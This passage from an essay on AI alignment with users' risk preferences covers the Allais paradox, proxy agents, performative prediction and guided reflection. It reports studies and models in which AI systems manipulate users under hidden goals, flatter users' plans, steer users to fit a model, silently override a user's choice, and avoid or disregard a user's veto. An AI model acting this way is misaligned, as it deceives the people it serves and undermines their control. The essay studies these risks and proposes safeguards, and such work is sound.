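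Under this critique, a system can still correct a user who reads 10% as 1%, because that is an error on any view and correcting it doesn't require assuming that the user has an inner rational agent. The same goes for most of the mistakes that tests of understanding find. The critique undermines the further assumption that once a learner has removed such errors, the remaining choices will fit a single utility scale. Savage's remaining choices didn't. A learner could guide users through Savage's steps one by one, as Dietrich and colleagues consider, but some users would keep D at the fourth step, and others might return to it the next time they saw a list of odds.

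### What AI researchers propose instead

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject both expected utility as the standard of rationality and the satisfaction of a user's preferences as the goal of alignment. Among the axioms, they mainly criticize completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may do neither, since a small pay rise for one wouldn't make it the better option. Such a person can avoid money pumps by never accepting an offer that is worse than one they have already turned down.

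This is a weaker defence of the Allais pattern than it may seem. The player who bought the lock had a definite preference in every choice they faced, so giving up completeness wouldn't have saved the penny. Other objections in the same paper apply more widely. For many utility functions, no feasible computation finds the choices that maximise expected utility. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so the theory alone predicts little. It also gives no basis for judging which aims are worth having. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from values and reasons that a utility scale leaves out.

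"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against matching preferences because they change over time and differ between contexts, so a system may have no single set to match. It proposes aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, and other systems with the standards of their own roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. If a user's choices show the Allais pattern, the system would then do what a good financial adviser would do. A good adviser would surely point out that the choices conflict with the independence axiom, check that the client understood, and hesitate to overrule a client who did. But advisers disagree about how cautious to be with a client's money, and agreeing on a role doesn't settle whether to follow the axiom.

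If a person still gives conflicting answers after reflection, this approach lets the system leave the options unranked. For example, if a user prefers C when shown the tickets and D when shown the list, the system can treat C and D as unranked and leave the choice to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system forced to rank everything may steadily push people towards outcomes about which they have formed no preference.

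Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on that. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box A would serve him badly.

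Unlike Fred, the Allais user has no hidden box to learn about. They already know the odds, and more knowledge could add little except how they would really feel after losing. Thinking faster would let them see the ticket table at once, but only some people who see it change their choices, as Savage did. The result may even depend on whether the extrapolated person looks at the ticket table or the list last.

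Yudkowsky allowed for such cases, using "spread" for extrapolations that could come out in many different ways and "muddle" for those that contradict themselves. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would take less agreement to stop it from acting than to make it act. Thoughtful people have disagreed about independence since 1952, so this rule would probably not allow the AI to correct anyone who violates it. Inaction is a sensible default for a system that could reshape the world, but it is less helpful to a user with savings in an account, because leaving them there is also a choice about risk.

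## How should an AI handle risk when it acts for someone?

A system that manages a user's savings has to act on some attitude to risk, even if nobody has settled whether the user ought to follow the axioms. It could copy the user's attitude, including any Allais pattern, or use one that its developer has chosen. These attitudes can differ a lot, because the developer is in effect making the same decision for thousands of people at once.

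### One user or thousands of decisions

An artificial agent that isn't morally responsible for its own choices acts as a proxy for some human, but it is often unclear which one. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The agent may stand in for its user, or for the designers and regulators who control the behavior of many such agents. Thoma argues that the agent should make different choices about risk depending on whom it represents.

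A bet that wins $200 or loses $100 at even odds gains $50 on average, but many people would turn it down because they would lose half the time. Over 100 independent plays, the average gain is $5,000. A person would lose money overall only by winning 33 times or fewer, since 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The chance of that is about 0.04%.

Thoma's main example has the same arithmetic. A rescue centre can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. Compared with the certain rescue, the gamble saves two more people or one fewer. Someone who faces this choice once in a career could reasonably save the one person. But a designer who settles 100 such choices at once would save 150 people on average by always gambling, and would almost certainly save more than the 100 guaranteed by never gambling. Thoma concludes that the designer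 should be risk neutral, which means caring only about the average. Engineers already make agents risk neutral in this way when they program them to maximise the expected value of an objective such as lives saved.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the gamble. Thoma also mentions a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 people on average. After 100 repetitions, this gamble still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than saving one person for certain each time. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 27,000 repetitions.

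The calculations also assume that the risks are independent, as Thoma makes clear. Investments usually aren't, because a market crash hits everyone at once. Suppose each of the 100 bets still wins half the time overall, but there is a 10% chance of a crash in which they all lose. The chance of an overall loss is then about 10%, and adding more bets cannot bring it below 10%. Copies of the same AI system also share their mistakes. If the system estimates a 50% chance of winning when the true chance is 30%, each bet loses $10 on average, and 100 bets produce an overall loss 78% of the time.

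Agents can also affect one another. Thoma's shorter version of the argument, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), points out that designers can look for the driving styles that are safest when self-driving cars interact, whereas an individual has to take the other cars' behaviour as given.

Pooling doesn't share out the money either. If 100 users each play the bet once, the developer can expect a good total, but each user still has a 50% chance of losing $100. A single user who makes many small bets does benefit, as long as they can afford to keep playing. Someone who starts with $300 and has to stop when it runs out has about a 24% chance of losing it all. A system therefore has a good reason to be less cautious about a user's small, frequent risks, such as whether to insure each new appliance, but this reason doesn't apply to a pension.

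Thoma finds serious problems both with following each user's attitude to risk and with taking the designer's view. In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200. Following each user's attitude respects reasonable disagreement about risk but can lead to more deaths overall. Taking the designer's view gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make themselves. The case for following the user's attitude is strongest when the gains and losses fall on that user, as they do with savings.

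### Matching the user's attitude

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare two ways of designing an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should take the risks that the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can set the attitude to risk and publish the tool's track record. They list seven arrangements, from the most user control to the least:

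1. The agent copies the user's attitude.
2. It copies the user's attitude within limits that rule out recklessness.
3. It starts from a default and adjusts partway towards the user.
4. It uses the typical attitude of the user's demographic group.
5. The user picks from a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
6. The developer fixes the attitude but varies it with the stakes and the type of decision.
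7. The developer fixes one attitude for everything.

How an AI should handle risk for a user depends partly on why the user cares about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if they care only about the money, but if they also care about not running such risks, the adviser has taken away something they valued.

Buchak thinks an agent that doesn't know its user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver doesn't need the passengers' permission to make them late by stopping to fix the seatbelts, but would need it to drive with the seatbelts broken. Thoma calls this principle attractive for agents that act for individual users. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that it counts losses but not missed gains, and so assumes the caution it is supposed to justify. Their example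 from the broker Charles Schwab, of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014, shows how large a missed gain can be.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

With a cautious default, a user who could leave the money invested would have ended up with about $500,000 less. But these figures come from one historical period, and a user who needed the money just after a 44% fall would have preferred the cautious default.

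Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that developers should learn attitudes to risk from hypothetical gambles, because people's answers depend too much on the stakes and the method, and a single theory may not fit even one person in every situation. They prefer to start with the user's actual behaviour and a general question about how willing the user is to take risks. Answers to that question predicted behaviour fairly well in a study of about 22,000 Germans. After a bad result, the agent could also tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions. On this view, a user's answers to the Allais problems are poor evidence about how to invest their pension, whether or not the pattern is a mistake.

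### Would people let an axiom choose for them?

A developer might try to settle this by asking users in advance whether the system may apply the axioms for them. The Bonn experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* tested something close to this by making people real offers of "choice assistants" that would take over a decision they hadn't yet seen.

People accepted 61% of the offers across the four axioms. They accepted 83% for stochastic dominance and 68% for transitivity, but only 40% for branch independence. Most people were willing to let a rule choose for them if it stopped them taking a plainly worse gamble, but not if it forbade the original Allais choices. Some may have declined because they preferred to decide for themselves. Based on Nielsen and Rehbeck's results, the researchers assumed that dislike of algorithms didn't explain the answers.

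A system can't work out who would give permission by looking at who already follows the axioms. People who accepted an axiom broke it in 41% of cases, compared with 39% for people who declined it.

People may also withdraw permission given in advance once one of their own choices conflicts with an axiom. In the group that saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it withdrew their acceptance in 36% of cases and changed their choice of gambles to fit the axiom in 11%. For the same four axioms, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had withdrawn their acceptance in 14% of cases and changed their choices in 44%. The experiments used different gambles and wording, so they don't show which result would hold for an AI system's users. But a system that got general permission when a user signed up should ask again before it overrules a particular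 choice to satisfy an axiom.

### Why a cautious agent might not ask

In a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI agent that is unsure what its user wants always does at least as well by proposing an action and letting the user veto it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the model with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree in the 60% of cases where the value is positive, and the average value in those cases is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

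The reasoning resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. According to the theorem, an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding, given some further assumptions, including that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly.

Agents that violate independence have no such guarantee. The player in Yudkowsky's game prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. If the player could see the first die roll before choosing, they would take the certain $24,000 after a low roll. Before the roll, that plan gives them a 34% chance of $24,000, the gamble they like less. They would therefore rather choose without seeing the roll, even though seeing it is free.

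Neth warns that an AI system built to share its user's caution could refuse information about the user in the same way. This can't happen in the hotel example if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, because asking then turns out at least as well as booking or not booking, whatever she wants. The problem arises when answers can mislead. Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 to Alice, and one in ten of her answers is wrong. An assistant using Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² would value asking at

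−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9

because there is a 95% chance of avoiding a bad booking and a 45% chance of a good one.

| Rule | Don't ask or book | Ask first | Book after hearing yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0 | −0.9 | 2.4 |

If the risk-weighted assistant heard a yes, it would book the hotel. But beforehand, it gives so much weight to the 5% chance of booking a hotel Alice hates that it would choose not to hear her answer. Neth notes that ambiguity-averse agents can also refuse free information.

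Maximising expected utility doesn't guarantee that Rob will obey Alice either. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, so booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking and obeying is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of them are misleading. If 2% are misleading, Rob would still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her after she says no. Hearing her answer does no harm in this case, but Rob would expect a worse result from obeying a no than from booking the hotel anyway.

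Developers could respond by building only agents that ignore their users' attitudes to risk, but Neth thinks this would have a serious drawback, since many people may want an AI to share their caution. A better solution is for the system to use the user's risk function only to rank the final options, and to follow fixed rules about when to ask questions and accept a veto. These rules can conflict with what the user wants. If Alice has the risk function in the table, she would rather the assistant forgot about the hotel than asked her. But an assistant that avoids its user's answers can't find out when its model of the user is wrong, which seems worse.

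### Attitudes that language models bring with them

An agent built on a language model may have an attitude to risk that nobody chose. In the tests by Ge and colleagues described earlier, reasoning models chose almost exactly as an expected-payoff maximiser would. If such a model managed one person's savings in that way, it would by default handle risk as the designer in Thoma's problem would prefer.

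Other models tend to be cautious, as GPT-4o and o1-mini were in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*. In that study's data from Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models' predictions in Chinese were further from people's answers than their predictions in English. Both models are old, but the result suggests developers should check whether users get different advice in different languages.

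Choosing for a particular user who has explained what they want is different from a model choosing for itself or imitating survey participants. A model's average caution also can't show whether it follows the Allais pattern or avoids ambiguity. To find out, a developer would have to give it paired problems like Allais's and Ellsberg's and have it choose once for itself and once for users with different stated attitudes.

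### Four policies for one savings decision

Suppose a user has $100,000 to invest for a year. When they set up their AI assistant, they chose A and D in the Allais problems, and they now tell it to put everything into a savings account that will return $102,000. A fund would return $120,000 with a probability of 80% and $60,000 with a probability of 20%. The user could also put half the money in each. The assistant is considering three models of the user:

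- **Misjudged odds.** The user wants the highest average return, and their earlier caution was a mistake.
- **Values certainty.** The user weights probabilities as in Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p².
- **Needs $75,000.** The user wants the highest average return but has to pay $75,000 for a house next year. Falling short would be as bad as losing another $50,000.

The table shows what each option is worth under each model, in thousands of dollars. The last column gives each option's largest shortfall from the best option under the same model.

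| Option | Misjudged odds | Values certainty | Needs $75,000 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 102 | 102 | 102 | 6 |
| Half in each | 105 | 100.2 | 105 | 3 |
| Fund | 108 | 98.4 | 98 | 7 |

If the assistant follows the user's raw choice, it uses the account. The user gets what they asked for and can easily predict what the assistant will do. If they misjudged the odds, this costs them $6,000 on average, and they may never find out.

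**The assistant could correct the choice silently.** It decides that the user misjudged the odds and buys the fund. If it is right, the user gains the most on average. If the user does need the $75,000, they now have a 20% chance of losing the house and don't know that the assistant overruled them. A developer who applied this policy to a million such users and was right about 70% of them would override 300,000 people who had meant what they said.

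**Show the conflict and ask.** The assistant should first ask how much money the user needs at the end of the year, because that question is easier than one about independence and the answer could rule out the fund straight away. It then sets out what each option could return, explains why A and D conflict under independence, and asks what the user wants. Asking takes time, and how the assistant asks can influence the answer.

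**The assistant can keep several models** and avoid any option that is very bad under one of them. If "very bad" means more than $5,000 below the best option, only the even split remains. This policy protects the user when the assistant can't tell which model is right, but it depends on which models the designer includes. If the designer left out the house model, the fund's largest shortfall would be only $3,600, and the assistant would no longer reject it. The policy can also be too cautious. If the assistant were 80% sure that the user had misjudged the odds and gave each of the other models 10%, the fund would be worth $106,000 on average and the split $104,500, but the assistant would still choose the split.

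Splitting the money would also override this user, who asked for the account. The fourth policy therefore suits decisions that the user has left to the assistant, or urgent decisions when the assistant can't reach the user. With $100,000 at stake and time to talk, the assistant should ask, and then use the account if the user still wants it. For a small purchase, it can do as the user says without asking, because the most it could save the user is worth less than the interruption.

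## Can an AI that guides reflection create the consistency it finds?

An AI that guides a user's reflection can create consistency, even if everything it tells the user is true. In the savings example, the assistant should ask the user and then follow the answer. But it also decides which arguments to show, how to word the question and when to stop asking, and each of these can change the answer. If developers reward the assistant for predicting its users accurately, it can score better by making them easier to predict.

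### How the questioner shapes the answer

An AI can influence reflection most directly by choosing which argument to present. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 53% of the people who read Savage's argument went on to comply with the sure-thing principle, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument moved to the Allais pattern. A system that presented only Savage's argument would report that reflection favours the principle, and one that presented only Allais's would report the opposite, even though both would accurately describe what their users did.

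Repetition increases the difference. Suppose a system shows one argument to everyone who disagrees with it, asks again, and stops asking each user once they agree. The table starts from the 59% who complied at first in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. It assumes that the same share of those who still disagree switch in every round, and that nobody switches back.

| Rounds of argument | Users complying, Savage's argument only | Users complying, Allais's argument only |
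|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% |
| 1 | 81% | 37% |
| 2 | 91% | 23% |
| 3 | 96% | 14% |

The later rows are probably too extreme, because people who resist the first round are likely to be harder to persuade. But the same stopping rule can create consistency without any argument, even if users don't think about the questions. Users who answered both Allais questions by tossing a coin would comply half the time. If the system asked again only after a violation, 75% would comply after one repeat, 88% after two and 94% after three.

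The default matters most for users who do nothing. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, participants left 47% of their conflicts with independence unchanged. A screen that applied the axiom unless the user objected would have recorded those conflicts as corrections. Users may also give the answer they think is expected (a demand effect), and an assistant that calls two choices "inconsistent" hints at that answer.

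These influences would matter less if users had settled preferences for the system to uncover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering. People favour a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its death rate, even though the odds are identical. They also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A guided conversation may therefore create a preference in a user who was nearly indifferent between C and D. That preference may be sensible, but the system would be wrong to report that the user had held it all along.

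### Why a better fit can reward changing the person

Developers often score a learner by its prediction loss. For each choice, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to what the person did, then average over all choices. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A learner that always assigns 50% to each of two options has a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigns 100% to the option the person chose has a loss of 0.

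Take a user who makes the safe choice 80% of the time in the first Allais problem and 20% of the time in the second. As in the earlier calculation, the best that a learner restricted to expected utility can do is predict 50% in both, for a loss of 0.69. A model that allows violations can predict both shares correctly, which gives

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50.

Now suppose the learner also runs the conversation, and persuades the user to choose safely 90% of the time in both problems. The loss of the expected utility model falls to

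−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33.

| Model | Influence on the user | Safe choices | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | 80% and 20% | 0.69 |
| Allows violations | None | 80% and 20% | 0.50 |
| Expected utility | Towards safety | 90% and 90% | 0.33 |
| Expected utility | Towards gambling | 10% and 10% | 0.33 |
| Allows violations | Towards a stronger Allais pattern | 90% and 10% | 0.33 |

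Adopting a better model of the user lowers the loss by 0.19, while changing the user lowers it by 0.37, so a learner scored only on fit gains most by changing the user. Its score is the same whether the user becomes cautious or reckless. The last row shows that a more flexible model doesn't remove this incentive. With that model, the learner would need to shift the user by only 10 points in each problem, so it might entrench the Allais pattern instead of removing it.

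This incentive exists only if training can change what the learner tells people, and if developers score the learner on choices those people make after the conversation. A model fitted to old answers can't alter them. Slight persuasion also barely reduces the expected utility learner's loss, which falls only from 0.693 to 0.688 when the share of safe choices in the second problem rises from 20% to 30%. A training method that improves a system in small steps might therefore not find this strategy quickly.

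The logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such scores makes this assumption, and cites a 1956 paper that states it explicitly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right once readers reacted. But under their formula for how readers react, the AI gets its best expected logarithmic score from a slightly inaccurate forecast of about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

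Better scoring rules can help with part of this. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence, a designer can choose a score whose best forecasts are as close as desired to ones that come true. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a user's pair of answers to the Allais problems has four possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a yes-or-no model. However, if a learner talks a user into playing safe 90% of the time and then predicts 90%, its forecast is accurate, so a rule that rewards only accuracy would not penalise it.

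### Training people to fit the model

Designers sometimes change people's answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Under one standard model, people prefer the route that has collected more points, while under another they prefer the route with fewer departures from the best possible play.

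The researchers tried to make people fit each model by displaying the relevant number beside each route, training people to calculate it, or rewording the question. The first two methods lowered the prediction loss for each model. When people moved to a different game after training, those who had learned to count points still fitted their model better than untrained people did, but those who had learned the harder rule did not. The researchers suspect that the harder rule had tired them out.

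Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves. They could check the results because they had taught everyone the scoring system in advance. There is no comparable way to check a user's attitude to risk. A better fit also didn't guarantee better learning. Training people to count points lowered the loss, but the rewards the learner inferred from their answers led to comparatively poor driving.

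The paper suggests that similar methods might work for models that include risk aversion. For example, a developer could train users to calculate expected utilities before answering Allais's questions. The Allais pattern would probably become rarer in the data, and the learner's loss would fall. But a user who values certainty for its own sake could learn the calculation as easily as one who had misjudged the odds, so the new answers wouldn't show which kind of user gave them.

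### Which version of the person counts?

Once an AI can change what people want, its designer has to decide whether it should serve their wishes from before or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment therefore does best by converting him.

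They compared eight objectives that a designer might use instead. The table applies five of them to a user who prefers D now but would prefer C after a month of conversations with an assistant.

| Preferences the system serves | Choice for this user | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user starts with | D | Ignores a real change of mind |
| Those the user ends with | C | Puts no limit on how the system changes them |
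| Those the user has at each moment | D, then C | Rewards steering the user towards wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| Those the user would have had without the system | D, unless the user would have changed anyway | Gives no credit for helping the user think |
| Only what every version of the user finds at least as good as inaction | Perhaps neither | Can prevent the system from doing anything |

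Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They regard ordinary chatbot training as close to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Asking a user "Are you happy with your revised choices?" has the same weakness, because the system has already influenced the user who answers.

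The formal description of a case doesn't settle whether the influence is good. Carroll and colleagues could make the same influence look welcome by changing the story about Bob and keeping the numbers. A tutor who teaches a user to combine probabilities and a salesperson who wears the user down could both change the user's preference from D to C. Telling them apart requires looking at how each changed the preference.

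Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on the influence. A designer would compare how the user's preferences develop with the system and under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and the speed of change. For the Allais problems, the baseline could be a page with both arguments and no conversation. They would also require that the system not increase factual errors and that users endorse the result later. Requiring later endorsement has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' second objective if the system has shaped the later judgement. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the caps or which baseline to use, and they haven't tested the proposal on people.

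### Knowing a weakness and exploiting it

A system that has learned a detailed model of a user's errors can also use it to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI is more dangerous when it learns people's irrationalities than when it learns their values. An AI that has learned only people's irrationalities can get its way without giving them anything in return, whereas one that has learned only their values has to offer them something worthwhile.

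They illustrated this with a simulated service that each day picks one of 1,000 videos and scores a point if the user finishes it. Let d be the distance between a video and the user's tastes, and e the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this user. The chance that the user finishes the video is exp(−d² − e²), and the video's value to the user, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100d².

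One video has d² = 0.2 and e² = 0, so the user finishes it 82% of the time and is 10 points worse off. Another has d² = 0.02 and e² = 0.5, so the user finishes it only 59% of the time but is 8 points better off. A service scored on finished videos will pick the first.

Across 150 simulated users, a service with information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them about 2.4 points worse off per day. With a service that chose the video each user would value most, users finished 46% and ended up about 3 points better off. Among the services scored on finished videos, the one that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm, but it did more harm as it learned their weaknesses.

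The simulation assumes that everyone knows which features are weaknesses, and that users get no benefit when a trick works on them. In the Allais problems, people disagree about whether a liking for certainty is a weakness, but a system can profit from it either way. For example, a user who values money in proportion to its amount and has the prospect theory weights used earlier, with γ at 0.61, values a 99% chance of $1,000 at $912. A system with this information could buy the chance for $913 and gain $77 on average. The trade leaves the user slightly better off if they really value certainty, though at a poor price, but if they have misjudged the odds, they have given up an average of $77 for nothing.

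Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching AI systems people's values directly, instead of having them learn people's biases and then infer their values from behaviour. This approach is hard to reconcile with systems that model biases to correct for them. It also makes the system depend on people's reports of their values, which guided reflection can distort. A developer who needs a model of a user's errors could at least keep it away from the component that writes messages to that user.

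### How strongly can conversation change people?

None of the experiments described here tested whether an AI can make people's choices obey or violate an expected utility axiom. Most measured political opinions, donations or purchases. They show that an AI told to persuade can be very effective in a single conversation, and that most of the effect then fades.

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI changed opinions more than ordinary people, professional fundraisers and champion debaters who had prepared for weeks did. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders'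 effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI also affected real donations. In a further test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

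Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An assistant could therefore mention both Savage's and Allais's arguments and still favour one by supplying ten times as much material for it.

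Training can make an AI system more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with 76,977 participants, trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's belief. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. For a small open model, this raised the average change in opinion from about 6 points to 9. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month.

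Changing what people believe may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the conditions that changed attitudes more did not have larger effects on behaviour. A user might tell an assistant that the independence axiom is convincing and still choose A and D. A learner should therefore record the user's choices as well as their stated opinion.

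*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to financial advice. In it, 233 participants discussed hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant, which in some groups had a hidden goal. In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases when the assistant had a hidden goal, compared with 28% or 36% when it was neutral (the paper gives both figures). Also giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference to these rates. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful, so asking users whether they felt manipulated would miss many cases.

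An AI without a persuasive goal can instead go along with what the user already plans. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Those who consulted an AI gave £25.80 on average, those who consulted another person £28.30, and those who consulted nobody £30.40, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Asked directly how to divide the money, the AI gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving about £37 on average. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations and almost never challenged it, while human advisers affirmed the plan in 47%.

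This agreeable behaviour would distort guided reflection in another way. An assistant that affirmed whatever its users had chosen would tell one user that choosing A and D was reasonable and another that choosing A and C was, then report that both had reflected and stood by their choices. Few users would change their minds, so a developer looking only for signs of persuasion would find nothing wrong.

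Longer relationships could have larger effects, or the effects could wear off as users get to know the system. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies often measure opinions straight after a single exposure, and provides data from people who discussed one topic with an AI over four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation, so the data don't show how longer relationships affect choices between gambles.

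### Safeguards for guided reflection

Giving every user the arguments on both sides removes the crudest form of bias. Supporters of each view should write the text for it, the texts should be equally long, and the system should randomize their order. If users who read Savage first comply with the axioms more often than those who read Allais first, the answers depend on the order. But balanced texts can't correct a slanted conversation afterward. To detect that slant, developers need a comparison group that reads the same texts without talking to the AI.

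Placebo revisions, which ask users to reconsider pairs of choices that are already consistent, identify users who change an answer whenever someone questions it. But as in the retirement experiment, they can't rule out that users feel pressure to be consistent. The system could also give users with consistent pairs the strongest argument for choosing differently in the two problems. If many of them then change their answers, they didn't hold their original, consistent answers firmly.

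A developer could use a control axiom to measure how much of a change comes from the persuader. The AI would argue for independence with half of the users and for its reverse with the other half, and the developer would explain the test to everyone afterwards. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second adopted the rule the AI argued for, most of the effect would come from the AI's skill or the users' wish to please. The comparison fails if the AI argues less well for the reversed rule, which scoring the AI on expected utility would encourage. It also can't show whether people accepted the real axiom because of a good argument or a false claim.

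**A later retest without the AI** would detect changes that fade after the conversation. If guidance raised compliance from 59% to 81%, and the gain faded as political opinions did in the two studies by Hackenburg's teams, 8 or 9 of the 22 points would remain after a month and about 3 after five to ten months. Consistency may last longer. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' retirement experiment, who had no AI persuader, kept about two-thirds of their improvement for two to four weeks. The retest should use new amounts of money so that users can't repeat remembered answers. It would miss manipulation with lasting effects, and it could wrongly flag a good argument as manipulation if the user had forgotten it.

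Developers can remove one incentive for influencing users by separating the system that asks questions from the one they score, although this doesn't detect influence. They could score the learner only on answers that users gave before hearing any argument. In the Allais example, the expected utility learner's loss would then stay at 0.69 whatever anyone told the user later, and the learner could improve only by adopting a model that allows violations. If the aim is to predict considered choices, developers could instead use answers from people who followed a fixed script that the learner can't alter.

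The separate questioner can still be biased. If developers reward it for pleasing users, it may agree with them as readily as the AI advisers in the donation experiment did. Two systems from the same company may also share training data and so favour the same side. The comparison group and the later retest are still necessary because they measure what happened to the users, whatever the system's incentives were.
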